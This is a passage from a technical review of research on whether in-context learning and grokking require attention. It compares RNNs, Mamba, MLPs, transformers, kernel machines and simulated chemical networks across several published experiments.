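The unreliable group looks better when judged by its best runs. With 90% bursty data, the best vanilla RNN peaked at 68%, the best LSTM at 67% and the best GRU at 82%, compared with 95% for Llama2. Random variation is unlikely to explain these scores, since the best runs without bursty data stayed between 46% and 54%.

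By the end of training, all three recurrent networks had lost most or all of their gains, with the RNN and the LSTM back near chance and the GRU down to 57%. Hyena's best run when half the data was bursty fell from 93% to 81%. Transience, the fading that Chan and colleagues saw in transformers, therefore also occurs without attention.

LightConv was the only architecture that never learned the task in context. It applies the same weights to its window at every step, whatever the input. DynamicConv computes new weights from the current input, and succeeded in some runs. Lee and colleagues think this difference may explain LightConv's failure.

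Lee and colleagues attribute the success of their recurrent networks to luck with the training settings, but the networks' depth and width may also have contributed. Chan and colleagues gave their recurrent networks as many layers as the transformer. Lee and colleagues also tried fewer layers, and added some wider recurrent networks with four or five layers to match the size of the other models. Depth and width determined whether Okpekpe and Orvieto's Mamba models could copy, so they could matter here too. However, the two studies also differ in other ways, and neither isolates the effect of depth and width.

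### What the best run and the average run measure

The two measures differ widely for RetNet. Its best run reached 88%, but it learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs. Those runs combine three learning rates, three depths, three random seeds and four bursty shares. One of those shares was zero, so 27 runs had no bursty data and could not have succeeded. Someone who had made only 20 of the other 81 runs would more likely than not have seen no success, and could easily have concluded that RetNet cannot do the task.

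The best runs show that in-context learning is possible without attention. The averages indicate how easy it is to achieve, which matters more to people who train large models because they cannot afford a hundred runs to get two successes.

But the average depends on which settings the experimenters included. Lee and colleagues tried only three learning rates, 0.001, 0.0003 and 0.0001, so they could have missed a narrow range of workable rates like the one Okpekpe and Orvieto found for Mamba. The averages are evidence that attention and some of its modern alternatives are easier to train on this task, but they don't provide a general measure of how much easier.

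### Tasks that memory cannot solve

In the character task, a network can memorize the labels instead of learning from the context. Lee and colleagues also used three tasks that rule this out, because the correct answers follow a new rule in every sequence. The first is associative recall. The second is linear regression, in which the network must work out a hidden vector from examples. The third is labeling a new point after seeing labeled points from several clusters.

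Every architecture learned the easiest version of all three tasks. On the easiest recall task, for instance, the best run of each scored at least 96% after 31 examples, the most that any network saw in training. The harder versions separate the architectures. This table gives results for seven of them on the hardest recall and regression tasks, again after 31 examples:

| Architecture | Recall accuracy, best run | Recall accuracy, average | Regression error, best run | Regression error, average |
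|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| RetNet | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| Mamba | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 2.55 |
| RWKV | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2.44 | 4.37 |
| GRU | 0.71 | 0.24 | 4.94 | 13.52 |
| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.16 | 4.39 | 13.79 |
| Vanilla RNN | 0.40 | 0.11 | 8.08 | 15.94 |

The regression error is the mean squared error, and a network that always answered zero would have an error of about 20. In the recall task, 0.80 is probably close to the best possible score, because sometimes the key in the question has not appeared yet.

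Mamba and RetNet match Llama2 on recall by either measure. On regression, the best runs of all three match ridge regression, and those of Mamba and RetNet come very close to Llama2's, but Llama2 is clearly better on average. The LSTM's best recall run is not far behind the others, but its average is very poor. RetNet does well on both tasks even though it almost always memorized in the character task. It can evidently learn in context when the task requires it, but rarely does so when memorizing also works.

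The models ranked differently on the clustering task. With eight clusters, Mamba averaged 54%, RWKV 53% and Llama2 52%, while GPT2 averaged only 24%. Guessing would give 12.5%. Llama2 and GPT2 both use attention, but they differed far more from each other than Llama2 did from Mamba.

### Prompts longer than those in training

Lee and colleagues tested whether models improve, or at least don't get worse, as they see more examples, using up to 1,023, about 33 times as many as in training. On the easiest recall task, the accuracy of Llama2's best run fell from 100% with 31 examples to 34% with 127 and 5% with 1,023. Mamba's fell to 27%. The vanilla RNN stayed at 97% or 98% throughout, and the LSTM at 99% or 100%.

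The same problem appeared in regression. With 63 examples, Llama2's error on the hardest version rose from 0.01 to about 17, hardly better than always answering zero. RetNet's error rose from 0.02 to 1.24 and then stayed below 2. No architecture performed consistently across all tasks and lengths.

Lee and colleagues suggest that some networks handle long prompts better because they rely more on nearby context. A vanilla RNN gradually forgets old examples, so a very long prompt affects it much as a shorter one does. This would help here, because the recent examples contain enough information, but not in a task where the answer depends on something much earlier.

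Attention itself doesn't seem to cause the transformers' decline on recall. When Lee and colleagues tried different position encodings, a transformer with the sinusoidal encoding from the original 2017 design scored 100% on the hardest recall task with 1,023 examples, while one with Llama2's rotary encoding scored 16%. On regression, however, every transformer version got worse on long prompts.

### Plain MLPs with the whole prompt as input

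Recurrent models and convolutions are designed for sequences, but a plain MLP takes a fixed-length list of numbers and has no built-in way to tell where one example ends and the next begins. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) gave an MLP the whole prompt as one long list to test whether it could still learn in context.

In the regression task, each example has eight numbers for x and one for y. The input consists of eight examples and a query, with a zero in place of the missing answer, for a total of 9 × 9 = 81 numbers. Each hidden unit in the MLP's first layer has a separate weight for each of these numbers, so it can combine numbers from different examples, which a transformer does through attention.

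This format requires the prompt length to be fixed in advance, although shorter prompts can be padded with zeros. It also uses separate weights for each example, so the MLP has to learn how to read an example again at every position, while a transformer applies the same weights at every position. With 26 examples, the list grows to 243 numbers, and the first layer needs three times as many weights as with eight.

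Tong and Pehlevan also tested a simplified MLP-Mixer, a design that consists only of MLPs but keeps the examples apart. Leaving out constant terms, each layer computes

φ(ZXW)

where each row of X is one position, W mixes the numbers within a position and Z mixes the positions. Multiplying by Z gives each position a weighted sum over all positions, much as attention does. The difference is that attention computes its weights from the content of the input, while Z stays the same for every input once training ends. The Mixer is therefore a fairly direct test of whether content-dependent weights are necessary.

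They compared the three architectures by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. With enough compute, all three came close to the error of ridge regression. With less compute, the transformer was somewhat better, though the results overlapped substantially.

The comparison matched compute but not data, however. Tong and Pehlevan trained MLPs for up to about two million steps on this task and transformers for at most 600,000, with 128 new prompts at each step. They point out that unlimited new data favours the MLP, and they expect that transformers could do much better than MLPs if data were scarce.

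When Tong and Pehlevan repeated Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the MLP, the Mixer and the transformer all switched from the list method to ridge regression as the number of training tasks grew. The effect of task diversity therefore does not depend on attention, although the transformer needed somewhat fewer tasks to switch.

The plain MLP did clearly worse than the Mixer and the transformer on longer prompts. With more than 26 examples, it did not learn regression in context at all, and its error approached that of always answering zero. The Mixer stayed close to optimal even with very long prompts, and the transformer usually did too, though less stably. The Mixer also has no attention, so its success suggests that the plain MLP struggles because of its input format and not because it lacks attention.

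In the classification task, each prompt contained eight labelled points from two clusters, followed by a new point from one of them. The clusters kept their labels throughout training, so the models could again have memorized them, but with 2,048 clusters all three architectures learned in context. The MLP's loss was slightly lower than the transformer's when little compute was used, and it stayed fairly flat as prompts got longer. The limit of 26 examples therefore applies to regression in this experiment, not to MLPs in general.

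### Tasks on which MLPs do better than transformers

Tong and Pehlevan also tried tasks that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. In one, match-to-sample, the network is given five points on a circle and a sixth point, and must identify which of the five is closest to the sixth. With less compute, plain MLPs reached a lower loss than transformers. They also did well when the test circle was larger or smaller than the training circle, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly.

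The MLPs had not learned a fully general rule, though. If the points always came in clockwise order during training, no network did well when the order was random. This included a version of the MLP that received the similarities between the points as input.

These results conflict with a proof by Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2023) that MLPs cannot apply relations to symbols they have not seen in training. The simplest such relation is whether two symbols are the same. In the proof, each symbol has its own input, which is 1 if the symbol is present and 0 otherwise. The weights attached to an unseen symbol's input never receive useful training, so the MLP cannot systematically tell unseen symbols apart.

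Tong and Pehlevan avoided this problem by converting each symbol into a random vector, as language models normally do. They trained an MLP on half of the symbols and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was well above chance with more than about 500 symbols in total, and nearly perfect with more than about 4,000. The proof holds for the input format it assumes, but whether an MLP can learn the relation in practice depends on the format and the variety of the data.

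### Where Mamba is ahead of transformers and where it is behind

MLPs are useful for testing what is possible, but Mamba is a more realistic alternative to the transformer in a language model. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) trained Mamba and transformers of similar size from scratch on a range of in-context tasks, usually for 500,000 steps. The two performed about equally on standard regression. Mamba was worse at learning decision trees, and the largest differences were on two other tasks.

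The first was sparse parity. Each input is a list of ten numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The positions of those two change from prompt to prompt, and the network has to infer them from the examples. If the positions are 2 and 5, for example, the answer is 1 when the second and fifth numbers are equal and −1 otherwise. There are 45 possible pairs, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so ten examples are usually enough in principle. Mamba learned this task, but the transformer did no better than guessing, even with prompts of up to 140 examples.

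The second was a difficult form of associative recall. The prompt contains 32 pairs of keys and values, each a vector of 20 numbers, and the network has to return the values for several keys. Transformers could do this, but Mamba struggled to retrieve the values accurately. The pairs contain 1,280 numbers in total, and Mamba has to keep what it needs from them in a memory of fixed size. Lee and colleagues' recall task required much less memory, since it used at most 40 different symbols, which may be why Mamba did as well as the transformers there.

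Both failures are weaker evidence than the successes. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a slightly wrong learning rate alone can make Mamba fail at recall, and a different transformer might learn sparse parity. But the retrieval result fits the limits of a fixed-size memory, and researchers have proved that such limits also apply to copying.

Park and colleagues then combined the two designs in MambaFormer, a transformer with Mamba blocks in place of its MLP blocks and another Mamba block at the start. They left out the usual positional encoding, since Mamba reads its input in order and can supply that information. The hybrid did about as well as the better of the two designs on every task, including sparse parity and retrieval.

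The hybrid's success suggests that attention and recurrence have different strengths, and that neither is simply a better version of the other. In these experiments, attention mainly contributed accurate retrieval from the prompt. In-context learning tasks differ widely in how much they benefit from retrieval, because regression needs a summary of the examples, which a fixed-size memory can hold, while recall needs the examples themselves.

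### Chemical reaction networks

The most unusual system in this group is a simulated network of chemicals that turn into one another. In *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to find which item in a list matches a query. For example, if the query is a noisy copy of the third item, the right answer is 3.

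The items and the query together form one long vector, z. The network receives it through its reaction rates:

kᵣ = σ(bᵣ + Kᵣᵀz)

where kᵣ is the rate of reaction r, σ is a function that keeps the rate positive, and the vector Kᵣ and the number bᵣ come from training. The reactions run until the concentrations of the chemicals stop changing. A final layer, also trained, converts these concentrations into an answer. With enough data, the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on kinds of items that were absent from training.

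The chemical network cannot compare the query with each item in turn, as attention would to solve this task, because each reaction responds to the whole of z at once. Floyd and colleagues call its method subspace projection. For each item, the inputs in which the query matches that item form a different region of the space of all possible inputs. Training adjusts the vectors so that each region leads to a recognizable mixture of chemicals.

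The smallest case shows how this works and why it can fail. Suppose that there are two chemicals, A and B, and that the prompt has two items, each a single number. With bᵣ = 0 and σ the exponential function, the final share of chemical A is

exp(A·z) / (exp(A·z) + exp(B·z))

where A and B in the formula are the two learned vectors. The outcome depends only on whether A·z is larger than B·z, and by how much. Now consider four possible inputs, each with two items followed by the query:

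| Input | Matching item |
|---|---|
| 5, 2, 5 | first |
| 2, 5, 2 | first |
| 5, 2, 2 | second |
| 2, 5, 5 | second |

Added position by position, the two inputs for "first" give 7, 7, 7, and so do the two for "second". Any weighted sum of the three numbers therefore has the same average in both groups, so no choice of weights can put one group above a threshold and the other below it. This is why Floyd and colleagues' two-chemical networks stayed at about 50% accuracy. They succeeded when the query was always the larger of the two numbers, because the network then only had to find the larger item. A network with three chemicals has six reactions, and so six learned vectors, and it could solve the full problem.

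Like a plain MLP, this method needs more learned parameters for longer prompts. A network needs roughly as many chemicals as there are items. If N is the number of both, and each item consists of D numbers, a fully connected network has N(N − 1) reactions, each with a learned vector of (N + 1)D numbers. For D = 8, the network has 480 learned parameters with four items and 4,032 with eight. A transformer can in principle use the same weights for a prompt of any length.

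Training data affected in-context learning in these networks much as it does in transformers, although the networks have neither attention nor layers. With few kinds of items and little variation within each kind, they did well on familiar kinds and poorly on new ones, because they had memorized the training data. Adding more kinds was not enough on its own. In an experiment with only 250 training samples, it did not improve accuracy on new kinds and reduced accuracy on familiar ones. Floyd and colleagues conclude that in-context learning requires data that is both plentiful and varied enough to make memorizing difficult.

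### Whether small tasks say anything about language models

All of these experiments use small models and artificial tasks, and in many of them the network can only succeed by learning in context. An MLP can learn regression in context after millions of training prompts, but this leaves open whether a model without attention would pick up the ability from ordinary text, as GPT-3 did. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to language tasks and larger models.

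The objection is weaker for tasks that networks can also solve by memorizing. In the character task and in Tong and Pehlevan's classification task, the training objective does not require in-context learning, yet networks without attention acquired it. But experimenters designed the data to make in-context learning useful, and each sequence contained little else.

Artificial languages are a step closer to text, and Park and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on them with mixed results. Xie and colleagues (2021) found that LSTMs learned in context more accurately than transformers, while Akyürek and colleagues (2024) found that transformers did notably better than the more efficient alternatives to attention.

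Lee and colleagues answer the objection most directly with models trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words a three- or four-year-old would understand. They trained all 13 architectures to predict the next token, with about 33 million weights and 5.12 billion training tokens each. They then measured in-context learning in the statistical sense, by how much the loss falls as a story goes on.

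Most of the architectures improved abruptly on this measure during training. Olsson and colleagues had seen the same jump in transformers and linked it to the formation of induction heads. Most of Lee and colleagues' models have no attention heads, so something else must cause the jump in those models, and the experiment doesn't show what. The transformers and Mamba had the best final scores, followed by other recent designs such as RWKV, RetNet, H3 and Hyena. The ranking was similar to that in the artificial tasks, which is some evidence that those tasks measure something relevant to text.

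Models' results on the artificial tasks did not always match their scores on the stories. S4 and H3 scored almost the same on the stories, but S4 did worse on the artificial tasks. The vanilla RNN scored poorly on the stories, although it outperformed both convolutional networks in the best runs of the character task. Lee and colleagues think text length may explain this, since the character prompts had 17 tokens and the story texts had 512. The LSTM and DynamicConv had similar overall loss, but the LSTM gained much more from context.

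Lee and colleagues also gave the models a few-shot task in plain language. Each example was a short event followed by a feeling, such as a girl who eats ice cream and is happy, and the model had to complete the last one with "happy" or "sad". Accuracy rose with the first few examples and then quickly levelled off for almost all architectures. They doubt that this was real in-context learning, because they think the examples mostly showed the models that the answer should be one of those two words.

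A harder version swapped the two words in every example, so that a girl who ate ice cream was sad. A model can answer correctly only if it follows the examples rather than what it learned in training. Most architectures failed. The clearest exception was Hyena, which has no attention and improved steadily up to five examples of each kind. But Hyena got worse with more examples in the ordinary version, and Lee and colleagues could not explain why the two results differed.

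The TinyStories results therefore resolve half of the objection, since networks without attention do learn to use context when trained on ordinary text. The best of them come close to transformers of the same size. It is still unclear whether they also learn new tasks from a few examples at this scale, because the small transformers did not clearly do so either.

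## Grokking in models without attention

Grokking does not require attention. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained an MLP with one hidden layer on the kind of arithmetic tables that Power and colleagues gave their transformer, and the MLP grokked. It is harder to tell whether attention makes grokking more likely, faster or slower, and most of the evidence comes from studies published in 2026.

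### A two-layer network and plain gradient descent

For arithmetic modulo 97, the MLP's input has 97 entries for each of the two numbers. The entry for the number itself is 1 and the others are 0. Each hidden unit k has a separate weight for every entry, so it adds one weight for the first number, Uₖ(n), to one for the second, Vₖ(m). Leaving out constant factors, the network computes

hₖ = Uₖ(n) + Vₖ(m)
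score(q) = Σₖ W_qk φ(hₖ)

for every possible answer q from 0 to 96, and the q with the highest score is its answer. In the simplest version, φ squares its input:

hₖ² = Uₖ(n)² + 2Uₖ(n)Vₖ(m) + Vₖ(m)²

The middle term matters because it depends on both n and m. Without it, each score would be the sum of a quantity that depends only on n and another that depends only on m, and no scores of that form can solve modular addition. An addition and a square are enough to combine the two numbers here, whereas a transformer uses attention.

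Gromov trained the network with full-batch gradient descent, in which every update uses all the training pairs, and without momentum, weight decay or other regularization. In a run on 49% of the table, training accuracy rose first and test accuracy jumped long afterwards. The test loss peaked just before the jump, so someone watching it would have had little reason to keep training. Grokking did not require regularization or optimizers such as AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight, but both made it happen sooner and with less data.

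Gromov's result refutes the claim that grokking requires attention, and an earlier claim that it requires regularization. A built-in symmetry of addition does not explain the network's success, because Gromov's MLP, unlike Manir and Rupa's, has separate weights for the first and second numbers and has to learn that their order makes no difference.

The MLP learned addition, multiplication and functions such as n² + m², but it failed on n³ + nm² + m, as Power and colleagues' transformer had. The MLP's test accuracy on that function never rose above 1%, even when it trained on 90% of the table. The difficulty seems to come from the task rather than from either architecture.

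### Grokking in a kernel machine

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking in a recursive feature machine, which is not a neural network. It first fits a kernel machine to the training data. A kernel machine predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to each training input. The recursive feature machine then measures which directions in the input affect the predictions most, changes the definition of similarity to emphasize them, and fits again.

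Each fit is exact, so the training error is zero from the first round, but test accuracy on modular arithmetic starts near zero and climbs to 100% after a number of rounds. The system has no attention or layers and does not use gradient descent. Its delay is measured in rounds, so its length can't be compared with a delay measured in training steps. The result shows that a learner can fit its training data perfectly, keep changing how it represents its inputs, and generalize only when that representation suits the task.

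### Three architectures at seven weight decays

To find out how readily different networks grok, Verma trained a four-layer MLP, a four-layer LSTM and a four-layer Mamba on addition modulo 97. Each architecture had 70 runs, ten at each of seven weight decays, and every run lasted at most 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This table shows how many runs out of ten grokked:

| Weight decay | MLP | LSTM | Mamba |
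|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.07 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Mamba, the LSTM and the MLP grokked in all 30 runs at a weight decay of 0.07. At 0.02, Mamba grokked in every run, the LSTM in one and the MLP in none, so a comparison at that setting alone would have suggested that MLPs cannot grok this task. The MLP's ten failures are limited evidence even on their own, because Verma's confidence interval for zero successes in ten runs extends up to a true success rate of about 28%.

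Verma summarized each architecture by its critical weight decay, the point at which a curve fitted to the runs gives an even chance of grokking:

| Model | Task | Critical weight decay | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | addition | 0.0511 | 13 of 70 |
| LSTM | addition | 0.0365 | 22 of 70 |
| Mamba | addition | 0.0144 | 46 of 70 |
| Transformer, medium | four operations | 0.0128 | 82 of 140 |
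| Transformer, small | four operations | 0.0077 | 102 of 140 |

The figures for the two transformers at the bottom of this table combine addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while the other three models trained only on addition. The transformers' lower figures therefore don't show that attention lets a network grok with less weight decay. In a separate set of 210 runs on addition alone, the small transformer's critical value was 0.0158, slightly above Mamba's 0.0144, and the confidence intervals overlap. Mamba has no attention, so attention can't explain why some models have low values and others have high ones.

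The estimate also varies within a single architecture. A Mamba model with half as many weights had a critical value of 0.0163, and the original model had a value of 0.0191 when trained on multiplication. The small transformer's two estimates differ by a factor of two. The MLP's value is still more than three times the transformer's on the same task, so the architectures probably do differ, but the estimates vary too much to show exactly how large the difference is.

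The models also differed in size. The small transformer had 0.82 million weights, Mamba 0.96 million and the LSTM 7.68 million. Size alone is unlikely to explain the LSTM's high value, since the medium transformer had 19 million weights and a much lower value. Verma also used a single learning rate for all the models. Okpekpe and Orvieto's recall experiments showed that a fixed rate can badly misrepresent one architecture.

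The time limit matters even more for interpreting the critical values. Stronger weight decay makes grokking faster. The small transformer needed about 1,090 epochs at a weight decay of 0.1 and 83 at 2.0. A run that failed at 0.02 may therefore have grokked with more time. With a limit of 100,000 epochs, all the critical values would probably be lower, and they might not fall by the same proportion. The table ranks architectures by how much weight decay they need to grok within 10,000 epochs, and the ranking could change with a different limit.

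### Whether MLPs or transformers grok faster

Manir and Rupa measured the length of the delay and concluded that it does not depend mainly on architecture. The ratio of 1.11 between the transformer's delay and the MLP's supports this, but it came from a weight decay that was not the best for either network. They then tried several weight decays for each and repeated the comparison at the apparent best ones, and later did the same for multiplication. All the delays are means over five runs:

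| Comparison | MLP delay (steps) | Transformer delay (steps) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, first settings | 45,600 | 50,800 | 1.11 |
| Addition, best weight decays | 26,800 | 50,800 | 1.90 |
| Multiplication, best weight decays | 24,800 | 35,200 | 1.42 |

The paper calls 1.90 its definitive figure and evidence that architecture has a real but moderate effect. The figure rose only because the MLP's delay got shorter. The transformer's mean delay was 50,800 steps at both weight decays, so the "best" setting did not shorten it.

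The reason is probably noise. Manir and Rupa chose the best weight decay from three runs at each value. At the chosen setting, the transformer's mean delay over those three runs was 24,000 steps, slightly shorter than the MLP's 25,333. When they ran the same setting with five seeds, the transformer's mean more than doubled, with a standard deviation of 38,745 steps. The gap between the two architectures in the five-seed runs was 24,000 steps, only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The data are compatible with no difference and also with a fairly large one.

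The optimizers are a bigger problem for the comparison. All the MLPs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, and all the transformers used AdamW. Manir and Rupa describe their settings as matched in the sense that they chose them with equal care for each network. They did not train an MLP with AdamW or a transformer with SGD, so any difference in delay could come from the optimizer. An optimizer that suits one network could also hide an effect of attention.

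The variation in delay within a single architecture supports their conclusion better. Raising the MLP's weight decay tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut its mean delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000. At one setting, an MLP took 45,600 steps with GELU, a smooth non-linear function, and 196,800 with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Both ratios are much larger than any between the MLP and the transformer.

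Manir and Rupa's results for four-layer MLPs show that a poor choice of settings can look like a limit of the architecture. With 256 units per layer, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.002, none of five runs grokked. An eight-layer MLP with extra components to stabilize training grokked in three of five runs, so Manir and Rupa concluded that deeper MLPs need such components. But their four-layer MLP grokked in all five runs without these components when the width was 512, the learning rate 0.03 and the weight decay 0.0005, so depth alone can't have caused the earlier failures.

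None of the networks that failed to grok reached 99% accuracy on the training set, so they had not memorized it. Manir and Rupa later explain that the weight decay was too strong for these networks to memorize at all. That fits the data better than the suggestion in their discussion of depth that the networks were trapped in a memorizing solution. With ReLU in place of GELU, two of five runs at the same setting grokked.

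Grokking clearly doesn't require attention, and these comparisons don't show that attention helps. Verma's transformers needed less weight decay to grok than the MLP and the LSTM, but about as much as Mamba. In Manir and Rupa's experiments, the MLP grokked faster than the transformer, if anything. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a network can need strong weight decay to grok at all and still grok quickly once it has it.

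### Fixing the attention weights

Another approach is to keep the transformer and disable the part of attention that responds to content. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) does this with a one-layer transformer that reads three tokens, the numbers a and b and an equals sign. Setting all the attention scores to zero before the softmax gives each token a weight of 1/3, so the layer still mixes the three positions but can't vary their weights with the input.

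Yildirim argues that addition doesn't need learned attention. The sum is the same in either order, so an equal mixture of the two numbers contains everything the network needs to compute it. Learned attention lets the network treat the pair (a, b) differently from (b, a), which might help it memorize individual pairs. If so, removing learned attention should shorten the delay before generalization.

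With uniform attention and standard layer normalization, all ten runs on addition modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy. Yildirim reports that training and test accuracy rose together, with no delay. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the final accuracy, because the published curves come from one run and no table shows when each run generalized. The runs lasted 20,000 epochs, and ordinary transformers with learned attention had all generalized within 9,400 at the higher of two learning rates. Yildirim also changed one of AdamW's settings for the uniform-attention runs only.

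Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) provide a better test in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*. They trained a similar transformer without layer normalization for up to 50,000 epochs. With learned attention, two of ten runs passed 95% test accuracy, after an average of 44,100 epochs. With uniform attention, all ten did, after an average of 4,880. This confirms that learned attention can prolong the delay. The uniform-attention runs still took thousands of epochs, but the paper does not report when they fitted their training data, so it is unclear how much of a delay remained.

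Other changes that left attention alone shortened the delay just as much. In the same transformer with learned attention, Hampton and colleagues rescaled the vector at each position to length 1 after every step of the computation. All ten runs then generalized, after an average of 4,500 epochs. When they also scaled each row of weights in the output layer to length 1, the average fell to 660 epochs. Adding a second layer to the original transformer also made all ten runs generalize, but after 16,660 epochs.

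The effect of attention depended on the rest of the network. Learned attention slowed generalization about ninefold in the original transformer, but it made almost no difference when Hampton and colleagues combined vectors of fixed length, a normalized output layer, no weight decay and a helpful choice of starting values. This version generalized after 720 epochs with learned attention and 680 with uniform attention, a difference well within the variation between runs.

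The results also depend on the task. Yildirim trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, where, unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs affects the answer. With learned attention and layer normalization, eight of ten runs generalized, after an average of 39,900 epochs. With uniform attention, five runs reached an average peak accuracy of 99.1% but were not meaningfully faster, so learned attention does not cause the long delay on this task. Fixing the vectors' length, which had helped greatly with addition, prevented the networks from generalizing within 100,000 epochs.

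### Moving the layer normalization

Layer normalization gives some clues about why attention sometimes slows grokking. It rescales a vector to give its entries mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, changing only which parts of it received normalized inputs.

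The transformer generalized fastest with normalization only on the inputs to its MLP, and next fastest with normalization on the inputs to both the MLP and attention. Normalizing only the inputs to attention was slightly faster than using no normalization. All four versions learned similar solutions based on periodic (Fourier) features.

To find out why, Singh and colleagues measured how much the training loss of a transformer without normalization would rise at each step if the vectors entering the MLP lost their differences in length. This increase was large while the network was memorizing and became smaller when it began to generalize, which suggests that the network had been using these differences in length as a shortcut for fitting the training pairs. Normalizing the MLP's inputs blocks the shortcut, and so does Yildirim's fixed length. In both cases, much of the delay has to do with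 what enters the MLP, a part that networks without attention also have.

Attention also affects how soon the transformer generalizes, depending on which of its inputs are normalized. When Singh and colleagues normalized only the inputs that produce queries and keys, the transformer did not generalize within 10,000 epochs and fell behind the version without normalization. When they normalized only the inputs that produce values, it generalized much sooner than the unnormalized version. The two effects probably offset each other when all three are normalized, which would explain why normalizing all three helped so little.

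The paper attributes the harm from normalizing queries and keys to reduced entropy in the attention weights. Entropy measures how evenly a position spreads its attention. With three tokens, it is 0 if one token gets all the weight and about 1.10 if each gets a third. The answer depends on both *a* and *b*, but a position that puts nearly all its weight on *a* has little information about *b*.

Uniform attention has the highest possible entropy, so the fast runs with uniform weights fit this explanation. Attention therefore seems to slow grokking on addition much more when it concentrates on too few tokens than when it covers both numbers. Similarly, Hampton and colleagues found that after 50,000 epochs, the entropy averaged 0.82 in their slow transformer and 0.98 in the fast one with vectors of fixed length. That is only a correlation, because the two models differed in several other ways.

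### The delay in MLPs that add their inputs

Manir and Rupa's MLP grokked late even though it has no attention and always treats the two numbers equally. It starts from the sum of their learned vectors, which contains the same information as an equal-weight average. In the two-layer version, the delay was between 20,000 and 210,000 steps in four runs, and a fifth run had not generalized after 400,000 steps. This is evidence against the explanation that learned attention causes the delay by treating the two numbers unequally.

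The comparison with the uniform-attention transformers is inexact because the MLP trained on 1,882 pairs and the transformers on about 3,830, and the optimizers differed. None of these studies ran the closer test of training both on the same pairs with the same optimizer. But the MLP's delay in generalizing is long enough to rule out learned attention as the general cause. In a transformer, learned attention can add to a delay that also has other causes.

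AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* that embeddings are one source of the delay in grokking. Embeddings are the learned vectors that a network looks up for each token, and both transformers and many MLPs use them. AlquBoj and colleagues trained two versions of an MLP on modular addition. One received the two numbers as plain numerical values, and its training and test accuracy rose together. The other looked up an embedding for each number, fitted the training set first, and generalized after a delay.

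This comparison does not cleanly show that embeddings cause grokking, because the task differed between the two versions. Numerical values preserve the order of the numbers, so modular addition is ordinary addition with a jump where the sum passes the modulus. Embeddings start with no information about that order.

Multiplying the numbers from 1 to 96 modulo 97 has the same structure as adding modulo 96, with the numbers relabelled, so the two tasks are equally hard for a network that starts from arbitrary symbols. The MLP with embeddings learned multiplication, again with a delay, but the MLP with plain numerical values failed to generalize because the order of the numbers no longer helps. Removing the embeddings therefore avoided the delay only where the numerical values made the rule easy to find.

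AlquBoj and colleagues suggest two ways in which embeddings might cause a delay. The first concerns batches. If each update uses only some of the training pairs, a number that is missing from the batch gets no new information, while weight decay still shrinks its embedding. On average, the embedding eᵢ of number i changes by

−ηλeᵢ − ηpᵢ∇L

where pᵢ is the probability that the number appears in the batch and ∇L is the gradient of the loss for that embedding. With 97 numbers, a random batch of 64 pairs misses any given number about 27% of the time, while a batch of 512 almost never does. This fits their finding that dividing the pairs evenly between training and test sets sped up generalization with small batches and made less difference with large ones.

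Gromov, Manir and Rupa, and Yildirim all used the full training set for every update, so no number was missing from any update, and their networks still grokked. Uneven updates can lengthen the delay before a network generalizes, but they cannot explain why the delay exists.

The second suggestion is that an embedding is hard to train because the next layer multiplies it by weights that are changing at the same time. AlquBoj and colleagues argue that this creates flat regions where training can stall, and that a higher learning rate for the embeddings helps. This explanation does not depend on batches, and it would apply to both transformers and MLPs.

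Gromov's network is a difficult case for the explanation that attributes grokking to the direct product of an embedding and a second matrix. As AlquBoj and colleagues point out, the first layer of such a network acts as an embedding, since it supplies a learned set of weights for each number. But the network adds these weights and applies φ directly to the sum, with no second matrix in between, so it groks without that product.

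## Experiments that change the optimizer, regularization or training time

Networks with and without attention can both grok, and the delay before they generalize varies widely even within one architecture. Much of the effect may therefore come from the training procedure. Researchers have tested this by keeping the data and architecture fixed and changing the starting weights, the regularization, how the loss is calculated or the length of training. Similar experiments show that models can lose in-context learning when they are trained for longer.

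### Large starting weights produce grokking

Grokking is uncommon on ordinary data such as images and text. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it there by making the starting weights larger than usual and the training set smaller. They used three kinds of data, each with a different network, and none of the three networks has attention:

| Data | Network | Training examples | Starting weights multiplied by |
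|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | MLP | 1,000 | 9 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | LSTM | 1,000 | 6 |
| Molecules (QM9) | graph convolutional network | 200 | 3 |

The MLP fitted its 1,000 images quickly and improved on new images much later. The LSTM, trained to judge whether reviews were positive, fitted its training reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000, though less abruptly. With standard starting weights, none of the three networks showed this delay. The LSTM comparison is less controlled than the others because the run with large starting weights also used weight decay and the standard run did not.

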